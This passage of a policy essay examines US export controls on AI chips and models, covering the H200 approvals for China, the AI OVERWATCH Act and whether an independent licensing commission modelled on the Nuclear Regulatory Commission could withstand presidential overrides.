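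This time the government would take 25%, through a tariff on chips ultimately bound for China. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) reports that critics have questioned whether the tariff is legal. Calling it a tariff probably matters, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 Act forbids fees for processing licence applications. Whatever its legal form, the payment gives the government a financial interest in the sales it is supposed to judge. The old Atomic Energy Commission, which sold Tarapur its fuel, had a similar conflict of interest.

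BIS put the decision into a rule in January 2026. Under the rule, it reviews applications to sell these chips to China case by case instead of presuming that it will deny them. Exporters must certify, among other things, that their Chinese customers check who is using the chips, to keep the Chinese military from using them. Total shipments of each chip to China may not exceed half of its American sales. According to Khawam, this limit would still let China buy nearly 900,000 H200s or their equivalent, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026.

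David Sacks, the White House official responsible for AI, argued that letting Chinese AI run on American chips was better than pushing China to build its own through export bans. The ban had helped Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei gain customers. But his argument depends on China letting American chips displace its own, and China seemed determined not to. Beijing told its technology companies to pause H200 orders, and when it began granting conditional approvals, it reportedly required the companies to buy Chinese chips as well. The vice chairman of China's semiconductor association said in January that the purpose of importing chips was "to catch up better".

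Critics focused on whether anyone could enforce the conditions. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, pointed out that buyers could redirect chips once they were inside China. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought no policy could allow the sales while being enforceable and protecting national security, so he favoured a complete ban. The United States also relied on a buyer's promises at Tarapur, but the IAEA had inspectors there, and an exporter's certificate is much weaker evidence than an inspection.

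### Who was to get the chips

For most of 2026 the public did not know how many chips Commerce had approved or for whom. On 19 November the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licence records. Commerce had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). That was about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to send.

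The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reported that they included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. The department added some buyers only after Commerce had cleared their licences, but it had already named Tencent in January 2025.

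Commerce approved 150,000 chips for a company that the Defense Department, which reviews export applications, had publicly linked to the Chinese military. The approval totals do not show whether Defense objected and lost or accepted the conditions.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, reportedly pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* attributes this claim to three unnamed people, so it is weaker evidence than the licence records. If the report is accurate, the pressure came from inside the licensing office and would not have required the President's signature.

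China did more than Congress to limit the sales. The first H200s reached the country only in August 2026, after Beijing began issuing import licences case by case, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent bought them, but most of the chips Washington had allowed the two companies had to stay outside mainland China. By December Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under the licences.

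### The June 2026 model withdrawal

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

In an executive order that June, Trump called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to thirty days before release, and he disclaimed any licensing requirement. But OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Lawfare's analysis describes the result as licensing in practice. A developer that knows Commerce can take a model off the market has good reason to agree to a voluntary request.

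Export controls can also affect a company's domestic business. A chip has to cross a border to reach a foreign customer, but foreign customers can use a model that stays on an American server. The rules can also count giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. A restriction aimed at users abroad may therefore be hard to apply without disrupting service at home.

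Anthropic would have had little time to fight the withdrawal in court, because a software company can lose customers in weeks. The 2018 Act also exempts decisions under it from the ordinary rules for challenging federal agencies, although companies can still argue that an agency has violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers.

### How the two decisions compare with Section 126

Trump announced the H200 decision, Sacks defended it in public, and BIS published a rule with its conditions. But the rule covered a whole class of chips, so it did not identify the buyers or the size of each sale. Carter's 1980 order specified the amount of uranium and the power station, and in his message he explained why he thought India should have the fuel.

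| | Section 126 override | H200 approval | June 2026 withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Allows an export | Allowed exports | Restricted a company's models |
| Earlier decision by an independent body | The Commission publishes its refusal, reasons and any dissents | None | None |
| What the President must determine | Withholding the export would seriously harm non-proliferation aims or endanger security | Nothing specific to a sale | Nothing he had to send to Congress |
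| Details of the export | In the order | Buyers and quantities came out in November 2026 | Not applicable |
| Wait before it takes effect | Sixty days of continuous session | None for Congress | None for Congress |

If Section 126 had covered the H200, and an independent commission had refused the sales, Trump would have had to tell Congress why withholding the chips was dangerous. Sacks's argument about keeping China dependent on American technology might have been enough, since the security half of the test is broad, but revenue for Nvidia and the Treasury would not have met it. Congress would also have known about the 150,000 chips for Tencent before they could be exported.

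Section 126 would have made much less difference to the Anthropic case, because it requires a President to explain himself when he allows an export, not when the executive branch blocks one. The Commission's 2023 order on nuclear exports to China at least specified which materials it covered. With a similar order for AI models, a developer and its customers would know what the government had restricted.

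The sixty-day wait would have been useless to Anthropic anyway, because the models were back in under twenty days. A waiting period guards against exporting something dangerous too soon, but a company that has already lost a product needs a quick decision on whether the restriction was justified.

### What the AI OVERWATCH Act would change

Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act eleven days after Trump's H200 announcement. The bill would let Congress review chip exports under a process modelled on its review of arms sales. The first version covered China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Maduro regime in Venezuela, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance* (2025). It required verifiable safeguards to ensure that exports would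 not strengthen these countries' military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, and it barred exports that would reduce the supply of advanced chips in the United States.

By January 2026 the bill no longer named Venezuela but covered any other country on an existing list of arms-embargoed destinations. It divided chips into two groups:

- **Chips like the H200.** Commerce would have to notify the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees at least thirty days before approving a licence, or sixty days during the summer recess. Congress could block the sale by joint resolution.
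- **More powerful chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell line.** Commerce would have to refuse a licence, and the President could not waive the ban. The same would apply to some weaker chips that companies first marketed after 1 January 2026, so that Nvidia could not design another H20.

The January bill would also have cancelled existing licences for these countries. Commerce could have issued new ones only after the administration had given Congress a strategy for staying ahead of China in AI. The bill would have written security requirements from the H200 rule into law, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026).

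Under the January bill, Congress would have heard about every proposed licence for an H200-class chip going to one of these countries, including those that every department supported, whereas Section 126 gives it only refused or delayed exports to review.

But Congress would have no independent finding to compare with the administration's account. Carter's opponents in 1980 could point to the Commission's refusal. Under the AI OVERWATCH Act, congressional staff would have thirty days to assess Tencent's safeguards themselves. Even if Congress found them inadequate, it would probably need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto.

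Arms sales suggest how hard it is for Congress to block an export. By Khawam's account, members have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales since 1976 without blocking a single one. Their influence comes mainly earlier, when the State Department informally tells the committees about a planned sale and usually holds off if a senior member objects. In February 2025, however, the Trump administration bypassed such an objection to $8 billion of arms for Israel. The bill does not provide for this informal step, and Khawam doubts that it would develop under an administration opposed to congressional review.

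The ban on the most powerful chips would restrain a President much more. To sell China a Blackwell, he would need majorities in both houses of Congress to change the law. Khawam worries that the ban could outlast the reasons for it, and would prefer notice and review for these chips too. That would be more flexible, but it would return the final decision to the President, who has a veto.

### From committee to the defence bill

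The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 on 21 January 2026, with one member voting present. A few days earlier, about a dozen conservative influencers had attacked it within two days in very similar posts, two of which contained the same typo. Nobody has established who organised the posts. Sacks also opposed the bill, and replied "Correct" when someone on social media called it an attack on the President's authority.

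The constitutional objection is fairly weak, because the Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce and the President licenses these exports under laws that Congress passed. Congress has also changed who licenses exports before. In the defence bill for 1999, it moved the licensing of commercial satellite exports from the Commerce Department to the State Department because it was worried about technology reaching China.

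Nvidia was the bill's main opponent, according to a former congressional aide in The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026). The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group that includes Nvidia, argued that this and two related bills could make American companies less competitive and complicate export policy. Some AI developers favoured chip restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who need those chips.

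In July, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's annual defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The defence bill was a sensible choice because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, but inclusion in the Senate's version did not guarantee that the measure would become law. An earlier chip bill, the GAIN AI Act, had passed the Senate and then dropped out of the final defence package after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it.

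The politics changed in November, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, confirmed a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy. House Speaker Mike Johnson said there was a "developing consensus" for limiting chip exports, according to *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (The Korea Times, 2026).

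On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to put the AI OVERWATCH Act and two other chip bills into the final defence package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this was the last approval the measures needed from congressional leaders. The negotiated version would ban Blackwell-class sales to China and other countries of concern for at least eighteen months and give Congress thirty days to block licences for other advanced chips. In January the proposed ban was for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Law's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026).

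Huang told senators the same day that he now supported the legislation. Banks reminded him that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against an earlier version. The change may have cost Nvidia little, since the company had already told investors to expect no revenue from China.

As of 5 December, Congress had not yet passed the package, and Trump could veto it. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thought Trump would have to sign it because he wanted the military spending, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of the chip measures up to a 65% chance of passing.

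## Whether an independent AI export licensor could survive overrides

The chip measures before Congress would leave export licensing with the Commerce Department. Congress could instead give it to a commission like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which refused to license the Tarapur fuel exports. Whether such a commission could survive presidential overrides depends on what "survive" means.

At a minimum, an independent AI export commission survives overrides if it can lawfully exist. A more demanding test is whether most of the exports it refuses never go ahead. It could also survive in a weaker but still useful sense if its refusals change the outcome even when the President overrules them, for instance by delaying an export or making it smaller. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has existed since 1975. President Carter authorised the fuel both times the NRC sent him a Tarapur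 case, but half of the uranium in his 1980 order never reached India.

### What Congress could lawfully create

Congress can set up a commission to license chip exports, but since *Slaughter* it probably cannot stop the President from dismissing the members. The Congressional Research Service notes that, in the Supreme Court's view, an agency exercises executive power when it enforces a law against private parties. Refusing Nvidia an export licence would almost certainly be an exercise of that power.

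The Supreme Court accepted that the rule need not cover a body with no executive power at all. Congress might therefore be able to protect the members of a commission that only examined proposed exports and published findings, while Commerce still issued the licences. Such a commission could not refuse an export by itself. Congress could give its findings more weight by requiring a vote on any export the commission criticised, but a court might then decide that the commission was exercising executive power.

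Procedural duties look more likely to survive in court than job protection for commissioners. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Court has never questioned the general rules Congress sets for how agencies do their work. A law could require a commission to publish its reasons and any dissents, as Section 126 does, even if the President could dismiss all its members.

### Proposals for an AI commission

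Several people proposed new AI regulators in 2026, mainly to control the release of models, not exports. Sunstein, a law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, made the proposal most like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), he suggested a five-member body that could make rules, investigate companies, impose penalties and issue emergency orders. He was unsure whether it should also grant licences.

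Sunstein thought there was a good argument for making the commission independent but doubted that Congress still had the power to do so. Instead, he suggested the President could publicly promise to dismiss members only for cause. No court could enforce the promise, but breaking it might be embarrassing. He did not discuss exports, or what should happen if a President wanted something the commission had refused.

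Other proposals would put the decision closer to the President. In September, Senate negotiators wanted a bill that would override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a pause until a new cabinet agency was in place. The administration was considering a regulator with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). FINRA, the model, is a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under federal supervision.

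Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argued that all of these plans would ultimately depend on an official whom the President could dismiss. Even the FINRA-like body would report to someone at the Treasury. That week, Trump had posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, preferred a private board to write safety standards and outside auditors to check whether AI companies met them. He modelled the board on the one that sets international accounting standards, which separated from the accounting industry in 2001. Securities regulators can veto that board's members but have no other power over it. A similar board for data centres could give Congress the independent finding it lacks, but the board could not stop a shipment, because only the government can require a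 licence.

None of these proposals seems to include an override procedure like the one in Section 126. An office inside the executive branch would hardly need one, since the President could tell it what to do. The omission is more serious for a separate commission, because dismissing commissioners would then be the President's main way to get an export approved.

### Agreements on the nuclear model

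Major nuclear exports also require an agreement between the exporting and importing governments. Nobody seems to have drafted a full equivalent for chips, let alone a rule on when a President could set it aside.

The nuclear rules show what such an agreement might contain. Kerr and Nikitin list nine guarantees that Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act requires from a country without recognised nuclear-weapon status. They include permanent safeguards on what the United States supplies and an American right to demand it back if the country explodes a nuclear device. The President can exempt an agreement from any of the nine under almost the same test as for an override, but the agreement then takes effect only if Congress approves it by joint resolution. The President needs no such approval to override the Commission on a single export.

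Congress sometimes consents to exceptions. Before approving the 2008 nuclear cooperation agreement with India, it passed a special law exempting that cooperation from some of the usual requirements.

The chip deals in the Persian Gulf look very different. In 2025 the Trump administration reached a preliminary agreement to let the United Arab Emirates (UAE) import about 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* found it unclear what rights the US government would keep over the use of the chips, what security information it would receive, or who could use the data centres remotely. New Lines Institute's *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation* suggested including chip trackers in the rules between the two countries. That would be a small step towards a nuclear-style agreement, because it would help the United States find out whether the chips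 had moved.

### The sceptical argument

A sceptic could argue that an independent licensor is not worth creating:

1. The commission will sometimes refuse an export that the President wants for foreign policy reasons.
2. The President will have an override, or will be able to dismiss the commissioners.
3. He will use one or the other.
4. Congress will not stop him.
5. The commission therefore makes no difference.

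Conflicts with foreign policy would probably be rare but important. The Commission referred few nuclear exports to the President, but large chip sales may cause more conflict because Presidents use them in diplomacy. In November 2025, Commerce approved chip exports to G42, an AI company in the UAE, and Humain, a Saudi one. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the sale as a core part of the "Compute Diplomacy" that followed Trump's visit to the Gulf that May. A commission that refused such a sale would disrupt a much larger set of agreements.

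It would also be hard to stop the President from getting his way, because he could dismiss members even of a commission that had the final say. The Senate could refuse to confirm replacements, leaving the commission without a quorum. But this would block the export only if the chip law left out the clause in Section 126 that lets the President act after a long delay. Without that clause, a hostile Senate could hold up harmless exports too.

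Whether the President would use his power is less certain. Carter overrode the Commission in both Tarapur referrals, while Presidents have let most import bans stand, but neither record is a good guide to AI chips. A President may also have his own doubts about a sale. Carter did after the 1980 refusal, but by then the State Department had told India that the fuel would come. A refusal issued before the President had promised anything might persuade him to drop the sale.

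The sceptic has the best evidence on Congress. In May 2019 Trump used an emergency exception to skip the review period for more than $8 billion of arms for the Saudi-led coalition fighting in Yemen. Presidents had used the exception only three times before. *Made in the U.S.A* (Giroti, 2025) recounts that both houses passed resolutions against the sales that summer and Trump vetoed them. According to Khawam, members of both parties threatened to abolish the exception after the 2019 sales, but it survived, and later administrations used it for Israel in 2023 and 2025.

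The commission could still make a difference even if the sceptic is right about the President and Congress. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had licensed the Tarapur fuel in 1980, Carter could have sent it without an executive order, a public explanation or a vote. Because it refused, he had to wait for a Senate vote, which he won only after Muskie had promised to hold back the second shipment.

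It may be partly true that notice to Congress would have been enough without a commission, since Church and other senators won this concession. But the unanimous refusal probably helped turn the House against Carter between 1978 and 1980, because members could cite it instead of relying on their own reading of the law.

A commission whose members feared dismissal could also do harm, because its licences would still look independent and Congress might examine a sale less carefully than if Commerce had approved it. The commission would be useful only if its members were willing to refuse an export and publish their reasons.

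### How chips differ from reactor fuel

India replaced part of the fuel in each Tarapur reactor about once a year, so the United States had regular chances to reconsider. An AI chip works for years without anything like refuelling. Giroti similarly argues that approval is the most important point of control for weapons because the supplier can rarely track or recover them later. In Iraq, 360,000 out of a million small arms disappeared between 2003 and 2008, although thousands of American troops were there. Chips in a large data centre should be easier to find than rifles, but finding them would not help much if the host government seized them.

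The difference is smaller while a data centre is still growing. A draft of the 2025 agreement would have given 100,000 chips a year, a fifth of the UAE's total, to G42, according to Malay Mail (2025). With deliveries spread over several years, the United States could hold back the next batch if the buyer broke its promises. The buyer would also want newer chips, replacement parts and software updates.

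But withholding these would not switch off the chips already running. The host might gain leverage from those chips, as India did from its spent fuel. It could threaten to let Chinese companies use the data centre if the United States stopped deliveries, and American officials would have more to lose with every batch they sent.

Chips are also easier to misuse from a distance. To get plutonium from the Tarapur fuel, someone had to have the fuel, but a company can rent computing power in another country without touching a chip. *America Makes AI Chip Diffusion Deal with UAE and KSA* argues that safeguards therefore have to prevent the diversion of computing power as well as of the chips. An inspector couldn't learn who was using the chips just by counting them.

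Remote access can help the supplier too. An American cloud company that runs a data centre abroad can cut off a customer from the United States, whereas the United States could not remotely stop India from using uranium that had already arrived. Khawam explains that the January version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would have exempted trusted American cloud companies from some licence requirements outside the countries of concern, as long as they kept ownership and control of the chips. This arrangement would work only while the host government left the company in control of the data centre.

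A chip commission would also have no equivalent of the IAEA inspections on which the nuclear criteria depend, and no settled way to account for who uses a chip and for what. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that AI models lack a common hazard scale, whereas nuclear facilities fall into hazard categories with required safeguards. It proposes that federal agencies publish such a scale within six months and that independent examiners work inside AI companies.

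Commerce's voluntary Validated End-User programme may be the nearest existing arrangement for chips. Commerce approves data centre operators in advance if they accept strict compliance measures, according to CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft*. The programme could give a commission something to check, but Commerce runs it and decides who qualifies.

The lack of agreed inspections would make a refusal easier to override. In 1980 nobody disputed that India had nuclear plants without safeguards. If a chip commission said only that it did not trust an operator's security, the President could answer that his own advisers did trust it. Congress could reduce this problem by setting conditions that outsiders could verify, such as American access to records of who used the data centre. Such access would require the host's consent, but not a new international agency.

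### Hypothetical: a commission refuses 100,000 chips

Suppose an American company applies to export 100,000 advanced AI chips, the same number as G42's yearly share under the 2025 draft, to a data centre in a friendly country. A five-member commission refuses because it cannot conclude that the operator would keep out users linked to the Chinese military. The President wants the sale because the partner has offered military cooperation and investment in the United States, but he does not dismiss any commissioners.

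The table applies four sets of rules to this case. In the last one, an office inside Commerce, rather than a commission, refuses the export. The AI OVERWATCH Act would not apply here even if Congress passes it, because it covers only China and other countries of concern.

| Design | Who decides | What becomes public | What could stop the export |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 126 as written | The President, by executive order | The refusal, with reasons and dissents, and the President's order | A new law, passed over his veto if necessary |
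| Notice with a joint resolution of disapproval | The President, unless Congress passes the resolution | The refusal, and the notice to Congress unless it is classified | A joint resolution, passed over his veto if necessary |
| Required approval by Congress | Both houses and the President | The refusal, the President's request and any recorded votes | Either house, by voting no or not voting |
| Licensor inside Commerce | The Commerce Secretary, or the President through him | Possibly nothing | Objections from other departments, or a new law |

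Under section 126 as written, the offer of military cooperation would probably be enough to meet the security half of the President's test. He would then have to wait for sixty days of continuous session of Congress. Kerr and Nikitin explain that the count restarts if Congress adjourns its final session before the sixty days are up. If he sent the order on 1 December 2026, the chips probably could not leave before early March 2027, and the newly elected Congress would have the full sixty days to respond.

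Congress would have to pass an ordinary law to block the export, and the President could veto it. Three months is short compared with the time it takes to build a large data centre, but it might be enough for the partner to accept stricter security to save the deal.

If the law required notice to Congress and allowed a joint resolution of disapproval, as it does for arms sales, Congress would have thirty days to object, or fifteen for exports to NATO members and some other allies. The President could veto the resolution.

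A law covering friendly countries might also let the president skip the review in an emergency, as the arms law does. The AI OVERWATCH Act has no such exception. Khawam defends this by arguing that no plausible emergency would require sending advanced chips to China, Russia or Iran, but that argument is much weaker for a partner under attack.

The best chance of a concession would come before the formal notice. For arms sales, the State Department typically gives the committees 20 to 40 days to ask questions in private. If the commission had already published its refusal, a senior committee member could ask for a specific change, such as better checks on remote users.

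An override could require approval by Congress, so that the commission's refusal would stand if Congress did nothing. Giroti supports a similar rule, based on two bills from 2021, for certain arms sales. To make sure Congress considers a request, the rule could follow Section 123, under which a resolution is automatically introduced in each house. If a committee has not reported the resolution within 45 days, the resolution moves on without the committee.

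Congress would not have time to vote on every chip sale to an ally. But if the rule applied only to exports the commission had refused, there might be very few votes.

This design would also give the President the strongest reason to dismiss commissioners, since replacing three of them could be easier than winning votes in both houses. Congress could try to prevent that by requiring the same votes whenever he dismissed a commissioner while an application was pending. He would probably challenge that rule as a penalty for using a constitutional power.

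If the licensor were an office inside Commerce, the Secretary could reverse its refusal, or the President could tell him to. Commerce would then issue an ordinary licence, and the 2018 Act would normally keep the application confidential. Commerce might still announce the sale, as it did in November 2025 when it said that G42 and Humain could buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But it would not have to reveal that its own experts had objected.

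A dispute inside the government can still delay an export. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* reports that bureaucratic infighting repeatedly held up chips for the Gulf. But opponents in Congress could do little with an objection they had not seen, and the President could end the dispute whenever he chose.

Under any of these designs, the President might also avoid the licensor by changing which exports need a licence, because a commission cannot refuse an export if the company does not have to apply. The Trump administration rescinded a Biden-era rule that had set strict chip limits for the UAE and most other countries, according to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*. In 2026 it loosened controls on the Gulf again, which Just Security warned could make it easier for China to use American chips through data centres there. To prevent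 this, Congress would have to write the licensing system for chips into law, as it did for reactor fuel in the Atomic Energy Act.
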